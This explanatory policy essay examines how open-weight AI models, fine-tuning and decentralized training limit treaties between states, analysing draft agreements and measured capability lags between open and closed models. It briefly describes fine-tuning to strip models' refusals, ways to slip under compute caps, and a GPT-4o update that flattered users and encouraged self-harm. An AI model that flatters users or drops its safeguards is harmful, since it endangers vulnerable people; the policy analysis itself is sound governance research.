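# Open-weight AI models and non-state actors as limits on treaties between states

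## What a treaty between states assumes about who holds dangerous AI

Developers of open-weight AI models publish the numbers that make the models work, so anyone can download, run and alter them. This complicates arms control for AI, because a treaty binds only states. Since at least 2023, researchers have drafted agreements under which governments would cap the size of AI training runs or forbid the building of superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at every mental task. These drafts assume that governments can find whoever holds a dangerous system and make them stop. That assumption is reasonable when the holder is a company with a building full of chips, but much weaker when the holder is a criminal group, a volunteer network or one person with a copy on a disk.

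Diplomats have begun to notice the difficulty. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) reports that US media listed misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors among three AI topics for the Beijing summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, though neither government confirmed this.

### Weights, fine-tuning and compute

A modern AI model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model's outputs are good. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes that large models have hundreds of billions or trillions of them. Nobody can reliably tell from the weights what a model will do, but anyone who copies the file containing them gets the model's abilities. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on an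 ordinary portable drive.

With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and users send in requests. The developer can therefore filter requests, check who its customers are, close accounts and withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases from OpenAI. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the older version. OpenAI had no way to reverse its release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main public library of models.

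"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source". Many developers publish the weights but withhold the training data and much of the code (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*), so a recipient can run and change the model but not rebuild it from scratch. The weights matter most for a treaty because they are enough to put the model to a new purpose. Most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, according to Hedlin (2026), *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*.

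Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples to change its behaviour. If a model refuses to write code that steals passwords, someone who holds the weights can train it on a few hundred exchanges in which such requests get a helpful answer, and the refusals may fade. Few people want to forbid fine-tuning, because the same technique turns a general model into a good assistant for tax law.

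The usual measure of a training run is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. The most powerful systems of 2024 took about 10^25 FLOP to train, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, or of hardware in one place, above which a rule applies. Scher and colleagues, for instance, would ban new runs above 10^24 FLOP, and they estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about four times that much to train.

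Thresholds of this size go together with large sites because a small number of chips would take years to reach them. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training. If it reaches half that speed in practice, sixteen H100s would take about four years to perform 10^24 operations, while ten thousand would take a little over two days.

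### The chain from a signature to a model

A treaty that aims to stop dangerous AI therefore works through four links:

1. A state signs, and accepts a duty to the other parties.
2. Its law binds the companies in its territory.
3. Those companies run large computing sites.
4. Those sites, and only those sites, produce the dangerous models.

Some drafts explicitly extend a state's obligations to the companies within it. One treaty text reproduced in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) forbids each party to develop superintelligence and also obliges it to "prohibit and prevent all such development within their borders and jurisdictions". A government that stopped its own development while a private firm in its jurisdiction continued would be in breach.

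Most practical verification work focuses on computing sites because they are the easiest part of AI to see. Wasil and colleagues describe how satellites could detect cooling equipment and waste heat, how electricity use could reveal a large cluster, and how customs records could show where the chips went. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues argue that computing hardware is easier to control than data or algorithms because it is physical. They think states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that on-site inspectors can often compensate when the technology for remote checks is missing.

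Whoever controls the site where a closed model runs also controls every user's access to it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes an example from June 2026, when the US Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic a letter saying that it needed a licence to export two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. The next day, Lawfare reported, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as a free download. A letter to Z.ai could not have removed the copies that people then made.

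Once a model's weights are published, people can run it without depending on the site that trained it or on the site's owner. This is true even if inspectors can see the whole site and the owner obeys every order.

Fine-tuning also takes a model's behaviour out of its developer's control. A regulator can test a model before release and hold the company to the result, but a month later people may be using a version the company has never seen. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of open-weight text models that people have tuned specifically to disable safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful tasks. Open models also tend to be altered several times in several countries, which makes it unclear whom to hold responsible. Licence terms give developers little control over how a model is used. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Chinese military users worked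 with Meta's open-weight models although the licence prohibited it.

Decentralized training, which joins many separate machines over ordinary internet connections to train one model, would make it possible to train new models without large sites. Wasil and colleagues list computing spread over several smaller sites as a weakness of detection from outside. Harack and colleagues base their proposals on the pessimistic assumption that training across scattered data centres will work with little loss, and they conclude that rules must then cover small data centres as well as large ones. A network of volunteers' machines would be even harder to regulate, because a small data centre at least has an owner and an address.

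### Why the assumption is load-bearing

The planning theorist James Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, calls an assumption load-bearing if the plan's success rests heavily on it, and vulnerable if future events could overturn it. In his example of a dinner for two, the assumption that the guest is free that evening is load-bearing, because there is no dinner without the guest. The assumption is fairly safe if the guest is a spouse on a birthday, but on a first date it is also vulnerable. Assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable are the kind that make plans fail.

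An AI treaty between states assumes that dangerous capability sits with states, or with companies and computing sites that states can find and control. Suppose every country has signed, the inspectors are competent, and no government runs a secret project. If people whom no inspector visits have the capability on their own disks, the danger remains and the treaty has failed even though every party complied. Much of the work on verification concerns states that cheat, and better verification of states would not prevent this failure.

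Whether the assumption is also vulnerable depends on the capability and the date. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, it falls a hundredfold in a little over four years. They accept that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued, but they doubt that anyone could monitor such machines and think it would be wrong to try. They therefore also propose restricting research into better algorithms, which would require states to control knowledge as well as hardware.

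Some critics think the whole approach starts from the wrong model. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* contrasts nuclear technology with AI, a general-purpose technology that is easy to download, copy and modify. The article also questions whether AI gives unskilled people real help with weapons of mass destruction. If it gives them little help, easy copying matters less, because copying threatens a treaty only if the copied models can do something a treaty ought to prevent. The assumption that states control dangerous AI therefore has to be tested separately for each capability. Dewar advises planners to name signposts, events that reveal a failing assumption. For an AI treaty, the obvious signpost is an open-weight model that reaches the capability level the parties meant to keep out of circulation.

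### Frontier treaties and misuse treaties

How much the parties must control depends on what they want to stop. One kind of treaty aims to prevent AI systems more capable than any that exist today. The draft in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an early example, and the proposal by Scher and colleagues is a fuller one. A misuse treaty aims to stop people from using AI, including AI that already exists, to break into computer networks or make biological weapons. Proposals often cover both. The review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) counts both malicious use and malfunction among the risks that such agreements address.

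At first, a treaty that limits frontier AI needs to cover only the leading training runs. If the best model in the world is a year ahead of the best open-weight model, a run that merely matches the open-weight model does not advance the frontier, and the parties can leave it alone. Few actors can afford a leading run, and those who can need many chips. Once the parties freeze the frontier, however, the developers behind it keep catching up, and the treaty eventually has to stop them too.

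For a treaty against misuse, the level of capability that makes a model dangerous does not rise when better models appear. A model that can guide an unskilled attacker into a hospital's network is just as useful to him after a stronger model comes out. Leading open-weight models trail closed ones by less than a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). If a treaty kept dangerous closed models out of criminal hands but left open development alone, criminals would get the same capability when the open models caught up, so the treaty would delay them only by the length of that lag.

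The three forms of diffusion accordingly do unequal damage to the two kinds of treaty:

| Form of diffusion | Effect on a frontier treaty | Effect on a misuse treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Small, unless the model can itself speed up AI research | Direct: every holder can use the capability |
| Fine-tuning | Small, as long as it adds little general ability | Large: it can remove the safeguards meant to prevent misuse |
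| Decentralized training | Severe once such runs can pass the frontier | Severe once such runs reach the dangerous level, which may come earlier |

Halting early can serve both aims. If states stop the leading training runs before anyone has trained a model that can help make a pathogen, for example, they also prevent that misuse, because there is no such model to publish or steal. Scher and colleagues insist on stopping early for a closely related reason. They write that once a model exists that could cause catastrophe merely by being run, governments must control inference (the running of finished models) as well as training, which takes more invasive measures. The same would apply to a model able to automate much of AI research, which is the exception in the table's first row.

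### What cannot be recalled and what can still be controlled

Özcan and colleagues say that open-weight models have "no undo button", and nobody seriously disputes that narrow point. Casper and colleagues note that a developer or hosting site can make a model harder to get by taking it down, but there is no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

Governments can keep some control over an open-weight model after its publication, because the weights do nothing until somebody runs them on a machine. Hedlin writes that some open-weight models need specialized hardware, while others run on a personal device. A government that tracks large chip clusters has some hold over a model that needs one, but almost none over a model that runs on a laptop. Khawam argues that export controls can still work after publication if officials apply them at the right chokepoints.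 Criminal law also remains available. Prosecutors charge people who use malicious software, even though no government can recall it once it has spread.

Researchers in any country can inspect and test published weights, as The Wire China observes, so openness helps rival governments check what a model can do without relying on each other's claims.

Controls on the use of AI are easier to evade than controls on training. Misuse is harder to prevent and trace when the model is open-weight, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary of the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. How much evasion a treaty can tolerate depends on the harm. Police do a decent job if they catch most of the people running AI-assisted fraud, but a single group they miss could cause a catastrophe with an engineered pathogen.

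## What treaty texts say about companies, private groups and published models

No treaty in force caps the size of AI training runs or forbids publishing a model's weights. The texts that would cap training are drafts by research and campaign groups, and the best-known signed convention on AI deals with human rights rather than dangerous capabilities. All these texts are written to bind governments and rely on them to impose the obligations on companies and private citizens.

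### How a treaty reaches private people

The most direct legal way for a treaty to reach private actors is to require each party to legislate. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to prohibit everyone on its territory from doing what the convention prohibits the state from doing, and to make it a crime. The criminal law must also cover the party's own citizens abroad. The United States did this in 1998 through an act of Congress that Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for AI.

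Such a law works if the police can detect a violation and identify who committed it. People who make nerve gas have to buy particular chemicals and handle them somewhere, so the police can question sellers and search sites. A large training run similarly needs chips and a lot of electricity. But someone who runs a downloaded model on a home computer and asks it for help with malware leaves almost nothing for the police to find until the malware turns up.

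In 2004 the UN Security Council went further with Resolution 1540, which binds every UN member, including those that never joined the weapons treaties. States must not help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and they must pass and enforce laws against it. They must also account for the relevant materials, guard them, and control their borders and exports. A similar resolution for AI could bind governments that refuse to sign a treaty, provided none of the five permanent members vetoed it. The duty to account for materials would be hard to apply to model weights, though. A stock check can reveal that a kilogram of enriched uranium is missing, but it can't reveal that someone has copied a file of weights, because the original is still there.

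Due diligence is a looser standard from general international law. The International Court of Justice held in the Corfu Channel case of 1949 that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Under this standard, a government is at fault for harm by a private person only when it fails to take reasonable steps against harm it knew of or should have foreseen. It therefore has to notice warning signs, such as a report from a foreign intelligence service, but does not have to detect every act. The MIRI draft, described below, is stricter if read literally. Each party "prohibits and prevents" the development of superintelligence, so a government would be in breach if a hidden group succeeded, no matter how hard the government had looked for it.

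Export licensing requires the most precise knowledge, because an official has to know the sender, the item and the recipient before the item leaves. This is possible with a closed model, since the developer handles every request. Once the weights are on a public website, there is no sender to apply for a licence, and US export rules generally don't cover published software. Scher and colleagues mention an earlier American attempt to control software through export rules. The government classed encryption as a munition and restricted its export until 1996. While those restrictions were in force, Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread abroad over the internet soon after its release in 1991. Scher and colleagues warn that a precedent proves only that governments can adopt a measure, not that it will work.

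### The limits in the MIRI draft

The most detailed draft, published in November 2025, is by Scher and colleagues of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The draft has fifteen articles, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes it as an agreement between the United States and China that other countries would join later.

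Article IV contains the limits on training:

- Nobody may conduct a training run above 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. The draft's term for this is post-training, and it includes fine-tuning.
- Anyone planning a run above 10^22 FLOP must wait for approval.

Training runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. Each party promises "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to exceed the caps, so the caps cover universities and private individuals as well as companies.

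A company that wanted to train a model using between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show its code and data to the Coalition Technical Body, an agency the agreement would create. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, would have to approve the run in writing. The company could use only techniques on an approved list. A companion text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same numerical limits but an easier procedure. If the agency neither replies nor asks for more time within 30 days, the company may go ahead.

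Under both texts, the parties are to assume that anyone who trains a model beyond the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Other governments therefore need not prove a group's intent before they respond. This presumption could be a serious burden for small groups. Formally, it would apply to a volunteer project that used 2 × 10^23 FLOP to turn a published model into a better translator.

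Governments cannot enforce a FLOP limit unless they know where the chips are. Article V therefore requires every cluster with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if their connections exceed 25 gigabits a second, or if they work on a job together. The definition also limits the chips' total memory to guard against decentralized training, while the companion text counts only computing power.

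An appendix to the MIRI draft estimates how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the limits, and when governments could expect to have registered them. The table below gives those estimates, along with times to reach the fine-tuning cap calculated from the same assumptions.

| Cluster, in H100-equivalents | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Expected registration | Most useful domestic methods |
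|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 hours | 1.2 days | Day 1 | Satellites, sales records, inspections |
| 1,000 | 1.2 days | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 | 12 days | 117 days | Day 100 | Inspections, interviews, sting operations |
| 16 | 73 days | 2 years | Year 2 | Mandatory reporting, payments to owners, sting operations |
| 1 | 3 years | 32 years | Never | None |

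Satellites can find large sites, but governments would depend on ordinary police work and on owners who come forward to find small ones. Scher and colleagues also suggest firmware that reports a chip's location, which they think would work particularly well against non-state actors, though an owner can decline the update. Article V gives the parties 120 days to find and consolidate all covered clusters, but the appendix allows until the second year for the smallest. By then, a hidden cluster slightly above the registration limit could have finished a run of 10^24 FLOP.

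The drafters chose sixteen chips partly because that many would need two years to reach the training cap, which is impractically long for a training run. Their figure is half the four years calculated earlier because they assume a lower numerical precision, at which an H100 works about twice as fast. The sixteen-chip limit protects the fine-tuning cap much less, since someone with sixteen H100s and no duty to register anything could reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days. Articles II and IV also lack a rule for adding up successive runs on one model, so a group could arguably train the same model ten times, staying just under the limit each time. An annex could add such a rule, but to enforce it the authorities would still have to learn about runs on unmonitored hardware.

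Article VIII of the draft bars the parties from allowing research that would sharply reduce the computation needed for advanced AI, including research on decentralized training methods that would let people build superintelligence outside monitored facilities. The parties also may not assist prohibited research, including by publishing or teaching it. Each state would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers and punish violations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They also estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI. Watching the few hundred critical staff might stop the next big advance, but it would do little to stop a competent programmer from applying methods from papers that are already public.

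A footnote to this part of the draft suggests that states might extend crimes against humanity to cover researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence. International criminal law applies directly to individuals, so enforcing such a rule would not depend entirely on a researcher's own government, although someone would still have to find and arrest the researcher.

### Non-parties and fugitives

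The MIRI draft's main approach to countries that do not join is to keep chips away from them. Under Article VI, parties normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines for making them, to non-party states and to anyone located outside a party state. Non-parties could still rent computing power in party states, under the agency's monitoring. If that proved too lenient, the drafters suggest, the parties could stop them from renting chips or from using AI models over the internet, though the second measure would affect only closed models.

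Article X encourages parties to look for dangerous AI work in non-party countries but does not oblige them to. If they find it, Article XII permits what the draft calls Protective Actions against "a State or other actor", which can include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes. Protective Actions must be proportionate and a last resort. The wording clearly includes private groups, and the threat might be credible against a private data centre in an uncooperative country. But the permitted measures all target hardware and facilities, so they are of little use against a group whose machines are in two hundred homes across thirty countries, many of them parties to the agreement.

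### Licences, and a convention that lets parties choose

*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years. It includes "rogue development by state and non-state actors" among the dangers that its international institutions must withstand. ControlAI relies mainly on licensing. Its brief for governments proposes turning national AI safety institutes into regulators that license companies whose models exceed certain compute thresholds and benchmark scores. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* and the treaty proposed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* also centre on compute thresholds.

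The plan relies on businesses that supply computing power to help a licensing regulator find companies that haven't applied for a licence. Cloud providers would check who their customers are and keep the ability to shut them down. This is a sensible way to catch an unlicensed start-up that rents ten thousand chips, but a group with its own hardware has no provider to report it.

ControlAI also wants to ban certain kinds of AI whatever their size, including AI systems that improve other AI systems. It limited this ban to "found systems", meaning systems that come out of mathematical optimisation rather than human programming. One reader pointed out that this describes nearly every useful AI system today. It also describes every open-weight model. Someone who used a published model to improve another one at home would break the rule, but the regulator would have to see what happens on private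 computers to know. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by regulating quantities of computation, but as a result it doesn't cover anything small.

Attempts to find ways the plan could fail have concentrated on China. *A Narrow Path* calls for regulators independent of politics, which is difficult to imagine in a one-party state. Local officials might shield a laboratory that brings their region growth and prestige. The laboratory might train several models just below the threshold, pass an audit, and then merge them into a more capable one. Possible remedies include international inspections like those for nuclear programs and the use of the Communist Party committees that already sit inside technology firms. These remedies may well help with firms, but they would not help regulators reach people who work outside firms.

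The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence shows what governments have been willing to sign. ITPro's *New international AI treaty is a "welcomed step" to improving safety* describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on the safe use of AI, with the UK, the EU and the US among the signatories. The treaty aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and has no compute cap or clause on publishing weights.

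Article 3 of the convention requires each party to apply the convention in full to its public authorities and to companies that act on their behalf. For all other private actors, a party must "address" the risks, either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each party declares its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change the declaration later.

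Such a clause makes it easier for countries with different legal traditions to join. A party that takes the second route also largely decides for itself how closely to look at its companies. This would be a serious weakness in a treaty about dangerous models, because if one party relied on voluntary promises, developers could publish models from its territory and people in all the stricter countries could download them. The convention does not cover national defence or most research on systems that are not yet available for use. A downloadable model is available for use, so its developer could not easily rely on the research exemption, but would face only the rules the home country had chosen.

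### Published weights and the case of Llama

None of the fifteen articles in the MIRI draft forbids anyone to publish weights, or requires anyone to delete or stop using weights that are already public. Scher and colleagues left out such rules deliberately. In their notes on Article IV, they count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and they consider it infeasible to prevent the use of these models because many are openly available. They think governments can prevent large modifications, which is the purpose of the fine-tuning cap. In a list of preparatory steps outside the treaty text, they also suggest that the US and China work out standards for open-weight models with regard to biological weapons and similar risks.

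Llama 3.1-405B illustrates how much the draft leaves in place. Meta published this model in 2024 and put the computation used to train it at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP:

(3.8 × 10^25) / 10^24 = 38

Llama is thus about 38 times over the cap on new training. If the agreement were in force, it would bar Meta and everyone else from training the model again. A group with sixteen H100s would need about 76 years to train it.

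Someone could still run the model, which is 38 times over the cap, without breaking any rule, because it fits on a cluster too small to require registration. Its 405 billion weights take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, and sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory between them.

The fine-tuning cap does apply, because the draft treats any further training of a pre-agreement model as post-training. The limit of 10^23 FLOP is 1/380 of what Meta spent. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token, a token being a word or a piece of one. For Llama this gives:

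6 × 405 billion ≈ 2.4 × 10^12 FLOP per token

At that rate the cap allows about 41 billion tokens of new training, and the first 4 billion don't have to be reported. That is too little to build a new frontier model but enough to teach an existing one a good deal about a narrow subject. Fine-tuning on a thousand exchanges of a thousand tokens each would take about 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly one four-thousandth of the reporting threshold. A limit low enough to cover this would also cover anyone who uses a single H100 for forty minutes, including a great many students.

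Llama's training computation was 38 times the cap, but that ratio is a poor measure of danger. A few months after Llama's release, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model beat Llama on most of the benchmarks it compared. Scher and colleagues estimate that V3's training used 3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a thirteenth of Llama's. The drafters cite a historical trend in which better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. If that trend continues despite the research ban, developers could match Llama within the cap a little over three years after Llama's release, and the cap would no longer keep even new models below Llama's level.

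### Whether a treaty against superintelligence can tolerate existing models

The drafters reply that the agreement is meant to stop superintelligence. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to bring it much closer just by being run. On this view, Llama can stay on people's disks indefinitely, because copying does not improve it and anyone who wants a far more capable model will need a large training run, which inspectors can see.

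This argument is convincing for Llama, because people have had the weights since 2024 and nobody has built a superintelligence from them. It also has some force for somewhat better models. A serious attempt to automate AI research would probably run many copies at once and test their ideas in many experiments. That takes more than sixteen chips, so the agreement would require the owner to declare the site. A small group running one copy of a good model is in a much weaker position than a laboratory running thousands.

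But the judgement dates from August 2025, and the draft would exempt any model that is public when the agreement takes effect. A model published the evening before would be treated the same as Llama. Developers who opposed the agreement might hurry to publish, since the articles give them no reason to hold back. Every year of negotiation also adds stronger models to the exempt ones. Once one of these could automate much of AI research, governments would need the controls on inference that the drafters hope to avoid by stopping early. They could start with the developer's servers if the model were closed, but for an open model they would need to supervise clusters that the draft deliberately leaves alone.

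Old models can also get better without a large training run. According to the draft's notes on Article XIII, a new way of prompting could make an old AI perform much better on a critical test, and the agency should watch for this. The agency could then lower the thresholds for future training, but it could do nothing about the copies already in circulation. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it gains some of the other's abilities, raises a similar difficulty. The draft counts the computation that adjusts a model's weights, but it is unclear whether it also counts the computation used to produce the training data. A new model within the cap might therefore benefit from computation far above it. The agency could keep distillation off the list of approved techniques, but that list applies only to runs over 10^22 FLOP. Distillation usually brings a student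 model closer to its teacher rather than far beyond it, so this is a modest worry for the superintelligence goal and a larger one for misuse.

A halt helps prevent misuse only of models that nobody has trained yet. A criminal who already had a capable published model on his own machines would still have it after the agreement, and no article would require him to report it.

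## How far open models trail closed ones

Most measurements from 2026 put open-weight models four to eight months behind closed ones, so a misuse treaty that covers only closed models can delay misuse by no more than that. The figure depends a good deal on the test, on what counts as matching a closed model, and on the date from which the gap is measured.

### Measuring a lag

To measure a lag, researchers choose a capability score and look up when a closed model first reached it and when an open-weight model did. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, uses its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single number that combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests. Three entries from its table of May 2026 are enough for an example:

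| Model | Access | Release date | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Closed | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | Closed | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | Open-weight | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 |

The open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored higher than GPT-5 but lower than Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro came out 153 days before Kimi, and until then Kimi's score would have been the highest, so Kimi was five months behind the frontier on its release day. The lag grows by one day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Without one, it would have reached 6.3 months by 28 May, when Epoch's study ended.

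The same three models also give a longer figure: GPT-5 had been out for 256 days, or nearly eight and a half months, when Kimi passed it. The five-month figure measures how far back one has to go to find closed models at Kimi's level. A government that wants to know when an open model will match today's best closed model needs a figure like the 256 days, but nobody can calculate it until the open model arrives, so most published lags are of the five-month kind.

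The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3 and its range for Gemini 3 Pro from 150.8 to 161.4, so Kimi might be the better model. Epoch therefore re-estimates the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results, and counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of them. This rule favors open models. If Kimi passed the test against every closed model from before February 2026 but failed it against Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February, its lag on release day would be about two and a half months instead of five.

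### A gap that narrowed and then stopped narrowing

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that open models were about a year behind closed ones. Around the end of that year, OpenAI's closed model o1 beat Phi-4, then the best downloadable model, by 20 percentage points on graduate-level science questions and by 29 points on hard competition mathematics, according to Epoch AI. In October 2025, Epoch AI reported an average lag of 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3). For January to May 2026, the average was four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

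At least part of the fall in the gap from a year to three months, after which it stopped narrowing, comes from a change in Epoch's methods between the studies. The 2024 study compared models on individual benchmarks, before the ECI existed. The October 2025 average goes back to January 2023, so it includes years for which Epoch had earlier found a much longer lag. If the lag had been twelve months throughout 2023 and 2024, those two years alone would have put the average for the whole period above eight months. This is only a rough check, because Epoch averaged over scores rather than days, but progress after 2024 cannot explain so large a discrepancy.

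The lag also varies widely around the average. Epoch counted DeepSeek-V2 as matching GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release, although DeepSeek-V2 scored a point lower. In the summer of 2024, Llama 3.1-405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

The increase from three and a half months to four is too small to show that the gap has begun to widen. Epoch calculated the 2026 figure day by day rather than score by score, and it had re-estimated the scores since the earlier figure. The first version of Kimi K2 rose from 134.8 to 140.6 while GPT-5 stayed at 150, which removed more than a third of the distance between them although neither model had changed. When Epoch required an open model's best estimate to exceed the closed model's, the lag for 2026 was six months.

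Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the gap is still closing. They consider a single series misleading because each benchmark suits the models of its time, so they divide the history into three eras and test each era's models on that era's benchmarks. They conclude that catch-up time halves with each era. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to close the gap that OpenAI's o1-preview opened in September 2024, and 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, which the article treats as the start of the current era.

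Three eras are weak evidence of a trend. The result for the latest era also depends on which closed model the lag is measured from. GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on the article's tests, and open models took six months to pass it, which means the lag fell by less than a third. The article also acknowledges that Kimi K3, a newer model from Moonshot, scores higher on its tests than Anthropic's Fable 5, but that its authors still prefer Fable for their daily work.

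Government testers have found somewhat longer lags than Epoch did. In May, CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In July, it judged that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, was similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months.

Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, but the open-weight lag is different from China's. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. That is about twice the lag Epoch found between open and closed models over much of the same period. One likely reason is that Meta, an American company, published some of the best open-weight models of those years.

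### Hacking and other separate fields

A general index can hide a long lag in the specific field a treaty covers. Researchers have studied hacking most closely. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for a technically minded novice to problems for a specialist with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, at all four levels of difficulty.

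AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks. The best known, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps to take over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI is less confident in this result because it has few such networks, and because a model can get stuck in one through poor long-range planning as well as weak hacking skills.

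In AISI's tests of models from January to September 2025, open models had lagged closed ones by six to ten months. So the gap in hacking ability was apparently still narrowing in 2026, although Epoch's general index no longer showed any narrowing by then. But AISI warned against assuming the trend would continue. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps it had ever recorded, and the results did not show that open models would make similar ones.

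In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding in rankings by the evaluator Arena. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. The testers also asked it to write attacks on 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 did not gain full control in any of the 41 cases, while the leading American models did so in 20 on average.

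In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, which was higher than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On 16 October Epoch AI published an index that combines several measures of hacking skill. Epoch's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on that index but was still six to seven months behind closed models. Counting back from August, GLM-5.3 was about level with the closed models of January or February 2026, before the April jumps. The index is better evidence than the CyberGym score alone, because a model that leads at finding flaws can still lag at the rest of an attack.

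An independent study of AI models' hacking skill, summarised in 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452*, had estimated that the earlier open model GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind closed models. The researchers combined seven benchmarks with 291 new tasks, and ten security professionals helped estimate how long the tasks take a human.

Few measurements compare open and closed models in specific fields other than hacking. In September 2026 Epoch published a test of visual and spatial reasoning in which models look at photos of half-built IKEA furniture and reason about the assembly. The best score had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind. Some leading open-weight models, such as GLM's flagship models, lack this ability because they handle only text.

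| Tester | What was measured | Open-weight models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability | Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI | General capability | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 (6 on the stricter rule) |
| CAISI | General capability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| CAISI | General capability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
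| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, combined index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Visual and spatial reasoning | Best available, September 2026 | About 7 |

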